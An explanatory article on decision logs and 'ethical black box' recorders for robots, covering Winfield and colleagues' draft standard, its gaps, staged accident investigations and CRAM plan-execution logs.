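# Black-box logging of robot memory and decisions

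## What a robot's decision log records

A decision log is a time-stamped record of a robot's inputs, the information it held, the decisions it made and, in some designs, the reasons for them. The recorder is the device or software module that stores the log. The log is mainly used after an accident, such as when a delivery robot knocks someone over or a care robot fails to call for help. Someone who did not build the robot then uses the log to produce a reconstruction, which is an account of what happened and why.

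*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots carry a recorder modelled on the flight data recorder in aircraft. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) warned that without a recorder, people affected by an accident depend on the manufacturer's goodwill for an explanation, and the manufacturer may lack the tools to find it. Driverless cars also count as robots here, and investigators have documented their crashes more fully than those of other robots.

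### Sensing, deciding and acting

A robot works in a repeating cycle. Its sensors measure its surroundings and the state of its body, its software chooses an action, and its motors carry the action out. Winfield and colleagues admit that this simplifies what is usually a complex set of connected processes. The most important complication for a recorder is that the software often chooses an action from working memory rather than directly from the sensor readings. Working memory is the information the robot holds at a given moment and uses for its next action.

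*A Memory System of a Robot Cognitive Architecture* (Peller-Konrad, Kartmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the working memory of the ARMAR humanoid robots at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. This memory has separate stores for objects (what they are, where they are and which way they face), for the robot's own joints and location, and for skills, including requests to carry out a skill and the results. A delivery robot can manage with just estimates of where nearby objects are, its current task, the goal of that task, and any command it has received but not yet carried out. Some designs, such as the CORTEX software in *Concept-Guided Exploration* (2026), arrange this content as a graph, with objects as nodes and the relations between them as links.

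The ARMAR robots keep working memory in volatile storage of limited size, so a recorder has to copy what an investigator will need before newer data replace it. When engineers write that a robot "believed" the path was clear, they mean only that its working memory held an entry to that effect.

### Two meanings of "black box"

The phrase "black box" is confusing in this field because it has two nearly opposite meanings: a sealed recorder that people open after a crash, and a system whose inner workings nobody can see.

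Both senses of "black box" date from the 1940s. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) traces the phrase to Royal Air Force slang for navigational instruments in the late 1940s. Harvard Design Magazine's *black box* dates it slightly earlier, to the wartime Bomber Command, and describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener later applied it to any system known only by its inputs and outputs. The Wordorigins entry *black box* quotes a 1949 article in the *Bell System Technical Journal* that treats the transistor this way, characterising it by electrical measurements at its terminals. Flight recorders got the name separately, from the habit of calling any electronic device in a housing a black box, whatever its colour.

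Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) use "black box" in both senses in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE. They apply the term to neural networks, which they describe as hard to make transparent, and to the flight recorder, whose function they consider essential in autonomous systems. Both senses can easily apply to a single robot, which is a good reason to call the device a "recorder".

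The black-box principle joins the two ideas. It means recording what enters the decision system, what the system holds and what leaves it, without recording the code that connects them. This goes further than the engineers of 1949 did with the transistor, since they looked only at the terminals and a decision log also copies working memory. The manufacturer keeps its program secret, and the investigator is spared reading it. (With a neural network, reading the program would explain little anyway.)

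*CoreSense* (2026) describes a record of roughly this kind. Each decision entry contains the claims the software selected, short codes for the reasons, identifiers of the earlier episodes it drew on, and hashes of the input and the configuration. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If the manufacturer later gives an investigator a configuration file, the investigator can compare its hash with the logged one to check whether the robot was running that configuration. The logged hash alone doesn't reveal the file's contents.

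Under this principle, an outsider still depends on the manufacturer. Somebody has to write the software that copies decisions and reasons to the recorder, and Winfield and colleagues note in the P7001 paper that logging reasons requires access to internal processes that a robot's ordinary programming interface would not normally expose.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A delivery robot rolls along a corridor at 0.5 metres per second, with a laser and a camera that both measure the distance to whatever is ahead. It turns a corner. The laser reads 2.4 m and the camera reads 0.9 m. These are raw values, readings as the sensors delivered them. The software trusts the laser more and combines the two with weights of 0.8 and 0.2:

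0.8 × 2.4 m + 0.2 × 0.9 m = 1.92 m + 0.18 m = 2.1 m

The result is a merged value, an estimate that the robot computed from several readings or sensors. The stopping rule applies when the merged distance is below 1.0 m. It is not, and the robot drives on. A full log might contain these lines:

```
14:03:07.200  RAW       laser_front = 2.4 m
14:03:07.200  RAW       camera_front = 0.9 m
14:03:07.210  MERGED    obstacle_ahead = 2.1 m  (laser 0.8, camera 0.2)
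14:03:07.210  MEMORY    task = deliver parcel; goal = room 12; pending = none
14:03:07.220  DECISION  drive_on  (alternative: stop)
14:03:07.220  REASON    obstacle_ahead not below 1.0 m
14:03:07.230  ACTION    wheel speed = 0.5 m/s
14:03:09.000  RAW       front_bumper = contact
```

Suppose both sensors were working perfectly. The laser, which scans a flat plane at knee height, measured the far wall, while the camera detected a low crate beneath that plane. No object was at the merged distance of 2.1 m. The robot reached the crate 1.8 seconds later. Every distance had shrunk by 0.9 m by then, so the merged value was still 1.2 m and the stopping rule never applied.

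With only the raw values, an investigator would see that the camera read 0.9 m, less than the stopping distance, and that the robot kept going. They would probably wrongly blame the stopping rule or the brakes, because the raw values don't show the distance estimate the robot acted on. With only the merged values, they would see an obstacle at a safe 2.1 m and a robot that followed its rule. They could not tell that a sensor had reported something closer, or judge whether the 2.1 m estimate was justified.

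### What the designer has to choose

Most choices about what to log come down to limited storage. Peller-Konrad and colleagues observe that a humanoid robot's storage cannot be large and fast enough to keep everything. One data object in their speed tests takes up 49,225 bytes. A single image of 128 by 128 pixels accounts for 49,152 of them, and the rest of the object, including its links and labels, needs only 73. At thirty such images a second, uncompressed, a camera would fill about 5.3 gigabytes an hour, even though the images are tiny by current standards. Designers therefore have a strong reason to drop the raw data that would have exposed the crate.

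A decision log can record working memory as snapshots or as a change log. A snapshot is a copy of all or a chosen part of working memory at one moment. It can be read on its own, but changes between snapshots are lost. A change log records each change, so an investigator can rebuild the state at any moment. Rebuilding requires a known starting state and every entry from then up to that moment, and one lost entry can make later rebuilt states wrong. Some robots combine the two methods. In the ARMAR robots, each update to an object adds a small time-stamped snapshot of that object. The CORTEX robot in *Building a Self-Explanatory Social Robot* (2025) keeps every change at one level and selected events with their causes at another.

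**Fixed intervals or event triggers.** If the delivery robot saved a snapshot every two seconds, at 14:03:07.100 and 14:03:09.100, the log would show an empty corridor and then a robot against a crate. A trigger that fires whenever a sensor reports a new object would have recorded the moment between. But triggers often depend on the robot's own software to identify events. Peller-Konrad and colleagues suggest saving data near significant points in time, which higher-level processes in the robot identify. This is sensible for running a robot but has a weakness for investigating one. The delivery robot's software detected nothing significant until the bumper touched the crate, so a recorder that relied on that software would have started too late.

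A log should keep both raw and merged values where storage allows. For speech, Winfield and colleagues recommend that a recorder ideally hold both the microphone audio and the speech recogniser's text, so that an investigator can tell whether the robot misheard a command or disobeyed it.

In an example from *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), a robot reports a gauge as normal with confidence 0.82, and the software decides to keep monitoring. The robot then reports the same gauge as abnormal with confidence 0.77. The software registers a contradiction, changes its decision to "verify", and merges the reports into a belief of 0.516 for normal and 0.484 for abnormal. These figures match each confidence divided by the sum of the two. By that arithmetic, two reports with a tenth of the confidence would give the same result, so the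 merged belief doesn't show whether the conflicting observations were firm or vague. The log preserves that information because it keeps both observations and their sources. The example is a two-entry sample that shows the software running from end to end, not a test on a working robot. The stakes are higher on a road, where an Uber test car's merged estimate of a pedestrian went wrong before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

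**Decisions with or without reasons.** A reason is a logged statement of the condition or goal that led to a decision. The P7001 draft ranks logging reasons one level above logging decisions alone in its scale for accident investigators. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner that has few behaviours and does not learn, and whose designer does not log reasons. That choice seems too relaxed, because the delivery robot also has few behaviours, yet without the reason line an investigator who had every merged value up to the collision could conclude only that the stopping distance was no more than 1.2 m, since the robot was still driving at that figure. Logs of earlier runs in which the robot did stop would narrow the range, but only if someone had kept them.

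The P7001 working group debated whether a log should contain explanations at all, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce bias or error. A logged explanation therefore needs to be checked against the other entries.

**Who can read the log.** A complete log is of little use to an investigator who cannot open the file or decode its format. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) lists two storage options, the cloud and a blockchain-based log that nobody can rewrite. They differ in whom the investigator has to trust. If the manufacturer runs the cloud storage, the party with the most to lose from the record also controls it. A tamper-evident log lets an inspector detect later changes or deletions, but it cannot reveal an entry that the robot never wrote. Privacy is a reason to restrict access, since cameras and microphones capture bystanders. *Towards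 Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left privacy as an open research problem, along with what data to record, how often, and for how long.

### Three questions for an investigator

Accident investigators in aviation and other industries traditionally ask what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent a repeat. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident staged around these questions. Volunteers played the exoskeleton's wearer, the witnesses and the investigators, who weighed the testimony alongside the recorder's data. For a robot, it helps to split the "why" into what the robot believed and how it chose to act on that belief, because false beliefs and bad choices need different remedies.

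| Question | Entries it needs | In the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Raw sensor values, commands from people, motor commands and measured movement, with reliable times | Camera at 0.9 m, wheels turning, contact 1.8 s later |
| What did the robot take to be true? | Working memory at the moment of decision, including merged values and their sources | Obstacle at 2.1 m, mostly on the laser's evidence |
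| Why did it choose this action over another? | The decision, the alternatives and the reason | Drove on and did not stop, because 2.1 m is not below 1.0 m |

Witnesses and security cameras can often help establish what happened, but they provide very little evidence of what the robot took to be true. On that question, a missing log entry may be as informative as a present one. Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional accident in which an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot raises no alarm. The recorder contains no entry for the fall, but it does contain the robot's spoken requests for help with a lost network connection. Together with faulty data from the navigation sensors, this suggests that the robot never detected the fall, rather than that it detected the fall and did nothing. The inference works only if the recorder would have logged a detected fall, which an investigator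 has to establish separately.

The log needs the most detail about the robot's choice between actions. A record of internal states alone gives the order of events, but an investigator must still infer the rule that led from one to the next. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* therefore goes too far in claiming that a record of the states of a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident would let an investigator discover exactly why it decided wrongly. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) is stricter, counting a decision as reconstructable only if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the rationale. In the invented log, the only alternative is "stop". If the robot lists every option it considers, it never considered steering around the crate, and an investigator would want to know why.

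No entry shows what would have prevented the incident, but a good log lets investigators test a proposed remedy by replay, which means running the robot's software again on the recorded inputs, unchanged or with one input altered. They can also change the software and keep the inputs. If the delivery robot's two sensors are given equal weight, the merged distance is 1.65 m and the robot still drives on at that moment. The camera's weight would have to exceed 0.93 for the robot to stop there. A rule that takes the nearer of the two readings would have stopped it at once. These tests require the raw values and a working copy of the software, which usually only the manufacturer has.

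## The ethical black box and its draft standard

In 2017, Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed a recorder for robots. They call it an "ethical black box" because they think it would be unethical to put a robot among people without one, though the device makes no ethical judgements itself. Its data format is published, so anyone can check field by field what an investigator would get from it.

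### The argument from aircraft

*The case for an ethical black box* proposes a device that, like a flight recorder, would continuously record sensor readings and relevant internal status. Investigators could use the record to establish how and why an accident happened and who was responsible. Winfield and Jirotka also think the public is unlikely to trust robots without this kind of transparency. In *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, a UWE Bristol post about the follow-up project, Winfield says the law should require the device in all robots. Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”* quotes him as saying that without a log, an investigator would find it "more or less impossible to tell what happened".

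Larger aircraft began to carry flight recorders in 1958. Winfield and colleagues recount that early models logged the position of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings such as the selected heading and speed. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield and colleagues describe a robot version with the same basic construction, a rugged unit that stores dated and timed records and, once full, overwrites the oldest. An aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car recorder as little as 30 seconds.

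The flight recorder analogy fits the box better than its contents. When pilots fly by hand, their control movements reflect their decisions fairly directly. A robot's decisions happen in software, and its motor commands show only the result. The closest thing in aviation to a record of those decisions is the log of autopilot settings.

Aviation also has institutions that robotics lacks. The first national air accident agency dates from 1915, four decades before flight recorders. According to Winfield and colleagues, information from major air accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. In the 2017 proposal, by contrast, the log is meant to help establish accountability. A manufacturer that expects its log to be used in court has a motive to record as little as the rules allow, so it matters a great deal what a standard makes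 compulsory.

### Three kinds of record

In 2022 Winfield and colleagues published *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* for social robots, service robots that interact with people. It specifies a software recorder that can run alongside the robot's control system or on another computer connected over a network. They call this version, draft 0.1, incomplete because it covers only the data and their format, and they ask readers for comments.

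The recorder holds three types of record, all in plain text:

- **Meta data (MD).** A single record names the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and a responsible person with contact details. The robot's serial number and operator are optional.
- **Data data (DD).** A single record serves as an index. It gives the number of robot data records, the dates and times of the oldest and newest, and the place in storage where the next one goes.
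- **Robot data (RD).** These records are the log proper, and they take up nearly all the space.

Every record starts with its type, size, date and time. The data follow in fields, each with a four-character label. The record ends with a checksum, which is a hash of its contents, so recalculating the checksum will almost certainly reveal any later change.

The recorder stores robot data records in a loop. If it has room for 400 of them, record 401 replaces the first, record 402 replaces the second, and so on, so it always holds the robot's most recent activity. If the robot keeps running after an accident, it may overwrite the records of that accident. In the fictional fall at home, the care robot is still moving about the flat when a neighbour arrives, and by then each new record may be replacing one from around the time of the fall. The draft has no rule for freezing the log.

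The suggested default is to record motor movements and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds, and camera images perhaps every 10 seconds, especially if the robot moves slowly. The recorder logs irregular events, such as a user's command and the robot's reply, when they happen.

The decC field records decisions. It holds a four-digit code for the robot's next action, such as turning left, stopping or speaking an alert, followed by a text string for the reason. The manufacturer or operator assigns a code to each action. The reason is optional, and a robot that omits it stores an empty string.

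### A robot turns away from an obstacle

The draft includes a sample record from a simple robot with two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors. Its main contents are these:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ebbD, ebbT | 20 April 2022, 16:40:20.000 | Recorder's date and time |
| batL | 255 | Battery level |
| actV | −175.54 and 102.09 | Angles of the left and right wheels |
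| irSe | 0.23 at sensor 6, 0.15 at sensor 7, 0.05 at the other six | Infrared readings |
| decC | 0020, "obstacle detected" | Decision code and reason |
| wifi | 1 and 255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

The readings from sensors 6 and 7 stand out from the rest, which suggests an object near those sensors. The software registered an obstacle and chose action 0020. According to a comment printed beside the sample, the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right.

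However, the record doesn't contain the words "left" or "right". An investigator would need the manufacturer's code list to learn that 0020 means a left turn, and a drawing of the robot to learn that sensors 6 and 7 are on the right. The meta data record has no field for the code list or the drawing. The wheel angles don't show which way the robot turned, because one record gives only the angles at a single moment. Comparing them with the previous record would help, but if the robot reports angles only within one full turn, as these two values suggest, a wheel that spun several times in 2 seconds would leave the same trace as one that barely moved. The draft has a field, actD, for the movement that the software demanded, but the sample leaves it out, so an investigator could not check whether the motors received the command that the decision implied.

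The reason is still useful, because without it an investigator would see raised infrared readings and a number, and would have to guess whether the two were connected. "Obstacle detected" shows that the software treated something as an obstacle and recorded that as the reason for its action. It doesn't show why the robot turned instead of stopping, or how high a reading had to be to count as an obstacle.

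### What the format costs and covers

Pictures dominate the storage. The draft's example of a full recorder includes images of 307,200 bytes, taken every 10 seconds. There are 8,640 such intervals in a day:

8,640 × 307,200 bytes = 2,654,208,000 bytes, or about 2.65 GB a day

The format stores images as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for each byte, so the total is twice that, about 5.3 GB. This estimate is probably high, because 307,200 is the number of bytes in an uncompressed 640 × 480 greyscale image with one byte per pixel, and the draft calls for JPEG files, which are usually much smaller.

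Everything else takes much less space than the hexadecimal pictures. Going by the field lengths in the draft, a record like the obstacle sample takes about 230 characters. One such record every 2 seconds adds up to roughly 10 MB a day. A 32 GB memory card would hold six days of the pictures or almost nine years of the sensor records.

The sample index record lists 400 robot data records. At one record every 2 seconds, they cover a little over 13 minutes. If pictures share the loop, each 10 seconds produces five sensor records and one image, and 400 records cover only about 11 minutes. Either span is far shorter than an aircraft recorder keeps, and shorter than the 24 hours of data that Winfield and colleagues give the fictional investigators in *Robot Accident Investigation*. The limit comes from the sample's record count, which the draft lets designers increase. Two separate loops would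 be better still, because pictures would not overwrite sensor records. A recorder could then keep pictures for a day or so and sensor records for months.

A single loop also creates a problem because records differ in length. When the loop returns to its start, an image record of more than 600,000 characters may have to replace a sensor record of 230. If it were written in the same place, it would overwrite more than 2,600 of the sensor records that follow. A programmer could avoid this by making every slot large enough for an image, but the draft doesn't require it.

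The recording intervals also limit the log. A robot moving at walking pace, about 1.4 metres per second, covers 2.8 metres between sensor records and 14 metres between pictures. The delivery robot in the invented example hit the crate 1.8 seconds after rounding the corner, so the whole encounter could fall between two sensor records.

### What the draft leaves out

Very little of the robot data is compulsory. Beyond the size, date and time that start every record, the only required fields are the robot's own clock time and the checksum, so a recorder that logged only the time every 2 seconds would comply. The draft could have made each field compulsory for robots that have the matching part. A robot without a camera still wouldn't have to store pictures, but every robot that chooses its own actions would have to record its decisions.

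The example of a full recorder shows how easily a log can omit decisions. Its seventeen robot data records include wheel angles, battery levels, infrared readings, three pictures and two user commands, but none contains decC. The timing rules don't give an interval for decisions either.

Leaving the decision codes to manufacturers is easier to defend, since a vacuum cleaner and a care robot make different decisions. But nothing obliges a manufacturer to hand over its list of codes. A standard could require a copy in the meta data record, which would fit the black-box principle because it would reveal no program code.

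The 2022 draft's most serious omission is working memory. The 2017 proposal called for "relevant internal status data", and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* proposed recording the internal state of the robot's ethical governor, the component that handles its ethical reasoning. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, expected the recorder to log the robot's operating mode and what it perceived the user's status to be. The draft has fields for the battery and the network connection but none for what the robot took to be true about its surroundings. It even lacks a field for the robot's position, which was on the 2020 list of what a recorder should hold.

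Manufacturers can define up to 99 fields under the label sysX, which could hold working memory, but an outsider would again depend on the manufacturer to explain the contents. For the delivery robot, decC could hold "drive on" with the reason "obstacle not below 1.0 m", and the camera picture might show the crate. The log would include the laser reading and the merged distance of 2.1 m, which explain the mistake, only if the manufacturer had created fields for them.

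The checksum offers little protection against tampering. Winfield and colleagues define the recorder as a system for "securely recording" data, but they specify a non-cryptographic hash, which only catches accidental damage, such as from a failing memory card. A forger can change "obstacle detected" to an empty string, run the same public calculation on the altered record and store the new result. The forger can also easily hide the deletion of a whole record, because the records have no serial numbers and the count in the index can be changed to match. Add-on recorders for service robots use cryptography to make such changes detectable.

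The sample records also contain errors:

- The sample index record bears the date 20 April 2022 but lists a newest record from 1 May, eleven days later. Its 400 records span 61 days, an average of one every 3.7 hours.
- In the example of a full recorder, the thirteenth robot data record, a command to run, is out of time order. It has the same time to the millisecond as the fifth, a command to halt. Its neighbours suggest that the true time was 11 to 13 seconds later, so an investigator who trusted the time stamp would miss a pause of that length.
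- The checksum has 4 characters in one place and 8 hexadecimal characters in another. The notes call for a 64-bit hash, which would need 16.
- The obstacle record lacks the robot's clock time, one of the few compulsory fields. Its stated total of 17 fields matches the list without that entry, so the omission is probably not a printing error.
- The label ebbN means the recorder's name in the meta data record and the number of stored records in the index.

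Mistakes like these are normal in a first draft released for comment, and most would take minutes to correct. Until someone corrects them, two programmers could follow the draft faithfully and build recorders that can't read each other's files.

### Keeping the recorder passive

Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder. Winfield and colleagues call this an important property, because the recorder must not affect the robot's operation. If the recorder cannot influence the robot, a recorder fault cannot cause an accident, and an investigator need not wonder whether recording changed the robot's behaviour.

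The draft conflicts with this rule in one place. It lists, as a benefit of a standard recorder, helping a robot answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?" The draft acknowledges in a footnote that the robot's control system would then have to read its own recorder, which violates passivity. The log's contents would then affect what the robot says, and a corrupted entry could mislead the user or crash the software that reads it.

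The two aims are compatible if the robot keeps a second copy of its recent decisions and answers questions from that copy. The recorder then stays passive and can also store the answers, since the draft has a field for the robot's text replies. An investigator could compare what the robot told its user with what it logged at the time. The answers may themselves become evidence. A 2024 paper from the same research group, summarised on UWE Bristol's page *Pericle Salvini*, examines the ethical, social and legal implications of robots acting as witnesses in accident investigations. A related project, Oxford Robotics Institute's *EBBHRD*, applies the recorder to dialogue between people and robots.

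Winfield's own model recorder shows that full passivity is hard to achieve. He wrote it for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, and aimed for a general module that programmers could adapt to any robot. *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (Robohub, 2021) explains that each robot needs a data structure that names its type and lists what to log. For the e-puck, the list covers two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code. Winfield suggests adding a number to the code, so that an entry could mean "turn left 40 degrees", and then a reason, such as "avoid obstacle right". The 2022 draft includes the reason but not the number.

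Winfield tested the recorder on a simulated e-puck because his robots were locked in the laboratory during the pandemic. Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 3* (2021) describes the test, in which the robot follows a black line and steers around a potted plant and a group of cylinders. Once a second the recorder sends the robot a dummy message, and the robot replies with 16 numbers: its clock time, two wheel angles, two motor commands, three line-sensor readings and eight infrared readings. The log data flow only from the robot to the recorder, but the recorder also sends requests, which the robot has to do some work to answer. Winfield expects that a recorder inside the robot would probably get its data differently, for instance by reading shared memory. An external recorder would most likely still have to request its data.

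The test also left out the decision code. The simulated robot had two behaviours, following the line and following a wall, and a single digit would have shown which was active. Without it, an observer has to infer the active behaviour from the sensor values and wheel commands, which is easy when a potted plant is in view but harder from the numbers alone.

The project built and tested a second recorder for MiRo, a robot that resembles a small animal. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions the tests as part of the experience behind the draft but gives no results.

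### The mock accidents

The team staged accidents and had people investigate them to find out whether such logs help investigators. This was part of RoboTIPS, a five-year project at Bristol and Oxford that started in March 2019. The investigators were to use why-because analysis, which tests each suspected cause by checking whether the outcome would still have occurred without it.

Winfield and colleagues had tried the method on paper with the fictional fall at home, whose victim they call Rose. They treated the fall and the missing alarm as two separate accidents. The robot had not caused the fall. They traced the missing alarm to the lost network connection, to robot sensors probably damaged by repeated cleaning with disinfectant, and to an alarm bracelet that Rose had forgotten to put on. The lost connection mattered most, because even a robot that had detected the fall could not have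 called for help.

The first staged accident used a similar story with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Winkle and colleagues had planned for an actor as an 85-year-old user, witnesses with no background in robotics, and investigators from outside the project, who would have one day to reach preliminary findings. The pilot in April 2022 was less strict. Winfield reports that five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the user (now called Ross), the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the housing manager, and two colleagues from Oxford investigated. Only the man playing Ross knew the full story. The investigators inspected the robot and the scene, read the log and interviewed all five.

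The investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident and recommended operational changes. Winfield kept the details secret because he planned to repeat the exercise with new volunteers. The repeat took place in July 2022, with one investigator from accident investigation and one from robot safety. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that they also reached the right answer and says that a full report will appear in a journal. The project's list of *Publications and useful links*, which runs to 2025, includes no paper devoted to the repeat.

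The two correct answers are encouraging but weak evidence for the recorder. No team investigated the same accident without the log, so it is unclear how much the log added to the interviews. In the July exercise, Pepper also followed a predefined behaviour, so the investigators had to discover only what the robot had done, which is easier than discovering why a robot chose one of several options.

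The second scenario, in June 2023, concerned a girl who becomes addicted to her robotic dog and distressed by it, partly because a virus changes the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation. According to RoboTIPS, the investigators used witness accounts and the log to find the cause of the misbehaviour. The scenario shows a limit of one-way data flow, which keeps the recorder from interfering with the robot but can't prevent a virus in the robot from sending the recorder false data.

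The project originally planned to stage its third accident with a driverless vehicle, but in February 2024 it instead used a powered upper-body exoskeleton made by the company Tribonix. This is the only exercise with a detailed published account. In the scenario by Winfield and colleagues, a warehouse worker named Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes onto shelves. He scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and accuses Paul of pushing him with the machine's added strength. Paul then ignores advice to take a break and keeps working alone. A box falls on his face, and he later says that the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from raising his hands.

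Two investigators inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed six people and then examined the log. The recorder was set up to store twelve values once a second on a laptop connected by Bluetooth. Six were readings from muscle sensors on the upper arms and the resulting decisions to drive the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of the two elbows. A fault on the day kept the muscle readings out of the log.

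The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but the investigators had low confidence in this conclusion because the muscle data was missing. Even a complete log might not have settled the question, because the position readings covered only the elbows and Paul could have shoved Mike by stepping forward with his arms still.

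The investigators were much more confident about the falling box. Every value in the log dropped to zero at the time of the accident, and they concluded correctly that the exoskeleton had lost power. The team had disconnected the power as part of the plan. The zeros alone were ambiguous, because they could mean either a failed robot or a faulty recorder. Winfield and colleagues report this point from the debriefing, although they also call the zeros clear and unambiguous evidence. The conclusion was safe mainly because the witnesses supported it. Paul described a machine that had stopped responding, and the paramedic could not move his arm because the exoskeleton was stiff.

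The same confusion may have affected one of the recommendations. The investigators proposed an alarm to warn the wearer when the muscle sensors fail, but the sensors may not have failed. The paper describes the fault as a failure to capture the data and reports that the exoskeleton was otherwise working normally.

As a remedy, Winfield and colleagues suggest a "heartbeat", a regular entry meaning that the robot is powered up and working. This would only partly remove the ambiguity, because a heartbeat sent over the same Bluetooth link would also stop if the link failed. The recorder should therefore log the state of the link as well. As Robohub shows, Winfield's 2021 e-puck code already returned different results when the recorder could not connect, when the connection broke and when the data were bad. The 2022 draft has no standard field for that result.

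The investigators also had trouble reading the log. Neither was an expert on exoskeletons, and they found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to understand. They wanted a tool that could plot values over time or play the recording back. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews so they could ask more pointed questions, but they warned that a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. The investigators were not novices, and Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had co-written the project's 2020 framework for investigating robot accidents, so the exercise did not test how an independent investigator would cope.

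The Responsible Technology Institute in Oxford reports that the project presented its draft standard to policymakers at a parliamentary roundtable in Britain. Winfield had promised further versions, but the project's publication list contains none, so draft 0.1 still has neither a heartbeat nor corrected samples.

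## Plan and belief logs in CRAM

*Becoming Action-aware through Reasoning about Logged Plan Execution Traces* (2010) describes a log from which software can work out the reasons for a robot's decisions. In the ethical black box, drafted twelve years later, a programmer has to supply each reason and may leave the field empty. Mösenlechner, Demmel and Beetz built the log at the Technical University of Munich as an extension of CRAM, the Cognitive Robot Abstract Machine, a toolkit for programming household robots. It records the parameters of each plan, the start and end of its subplans, their outcomes, and the robot's beliefs during execution. They built it for debugging and for helping a robot recover from its own failures, which involve many of the same questions as an accident investigation.

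### What the log stores

A CRAM plan is a program that breaks a job into smaller jobs. To put a mug on a table, it runs one subplan to find the mug, another to get it into the robot's hand and a third to set it down. Each piece of program that runs gets a task record, and the records form a tree with the whole job at the top. Slightly simplified, the paper's example of a record looks like this:

```
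TASK        T-6
SUPERTASK   T-4
GOAL        ACHIEVE (OBJECT-CARRIED DES-17)
VARIABLE    OBS = empty            (start of T-4)
            OBS = DES-17, DES-18   (end of T-7)
STATUS      created TI10, active TI10, done TI13
```

Task T-6, part of T-4, was to have the robot carry an object. DES-17 is a designator, a symbolic description such as "white mug on the table", which the software turns into coordinates only when it needs them. The variable OBS was empty at first and held two object descriptions after task T-7 ended.

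CRAM stores values that change during a run in fluents, variables that the program can wait for or react to. The robot's estimated position and the status of every task are fluents. Whenever a fluent changes, CRAM logs its identifier, a time stamp and the complete new value rather than the difference from the old one. A lost entry therefore misleads the reader only until that fluent changes again.

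Some fluents combine others. For example, "cup-gripped?" becomes true only when the hand is close enough to the cup's handle and at the right angle, and both fingers are pressing hard enough. The log should therefore record both the conclusion that the robot had gripped the cup and the values that led to it.

### From log entries to logic

The software presents these entries as facts in first-order logic, a formal language for describing the properties of things and the relations between them. Some facts come straight from the log, such as a task's goal, its outcome or the value of a fluent at a given time. Rules derive the rest. When "cup-gripped?" changes, one rule registers contact between the gripper and the cup. If the manipulation software then reports success, a second rule registers a pick-up, and a third derives from it that the cup is in the robot's hand.

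A query is a logical statement with blanks, and the software searches for values that make the whole statement true. Mösenlechner and colleagues give this query for whether the robot grasped anything green:

```
Task(tsk) ∧ TaskGoal(tsk, Achieve(ObjectInHand(obj)))
∧ TaskEnd(tsk, t)
∧ DesignatorPropertyAt(obj, Color(Green), t)
```

The sign ∧ means "and". The query searches for a task whose goal was to get some object into the hand, takes the time at which the task ended, and checks whether the object's description included "green" at that time. The plan need not have specified colour, because the robot adds properties to a description as it perceives them. The query needs a time because descriptions can change, as when a full cup is emptied.

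However, the query would count a green cup that the robot reached for and missed as grasped, because a failed task also ends. Adding a condition on the task's outcome would fix this. The paper's rule for "in the hand" looks for a pick-up within the period in question, so it would miss a cup that the robot was already holding when the period began. Both faults are easy to fix, but they show that an investigator has to check the rules as well as the log.

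### Why did the robot open the cupboard?

The paper opens with an example of a robot that is asked why it opened a cupboard door and might answer that it believed Michael's cup was inside. The paper doesn't give a query for this question, but its predicates are almost enough to build one. The query below adds an "Opened" state, which isn't in the paper's list, and assumes the robot was fetching the cup for the table.

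| Step | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The action | TaskGoal(a, Achieve(Opened(Cupboard))) ∧ TaskStart(a, t) | Task a, which started at time t |
| The subplan it served | Subtask+(b, a) ∧ TaskGoal(b, Perceive(x)) | Task b, which was to check whether the cup was visible |
| The parent goal | Subtask+(c, b) ∧ TaskGoal(c, Achieve(y)) | Task c, which was to get the cup onto the table |
| The belief at that moment | Holds(Loc(Cup, place), t) | place = Cupboard |

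"Subtask+" finds a task at any depth below another, so the search can skip the loops and helper routines in between. The second step fits how CRAM treats perception. A "perceive" subplan may not change the world permanently, but it may open a cupboard to look inside as long as it closes it afterwards.

The first three steps are reliable because the tree records which task ran as part of which. The fourth is weaker because it only finds a belief that the robot held when it opened the door. The robot held many beliefs then, and the query returns this one only because whoever wrote it thought the cup's location was relevant. If the plan searched every cupboard in turn, the four steps would give the same answers even though the belief had not influenced the search. To rule that out, an investigator could look up how the software had filled in the designator for the place to search, or read the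 plan itself. The CORTEX robots address this problem more directly by storing causal links between events.

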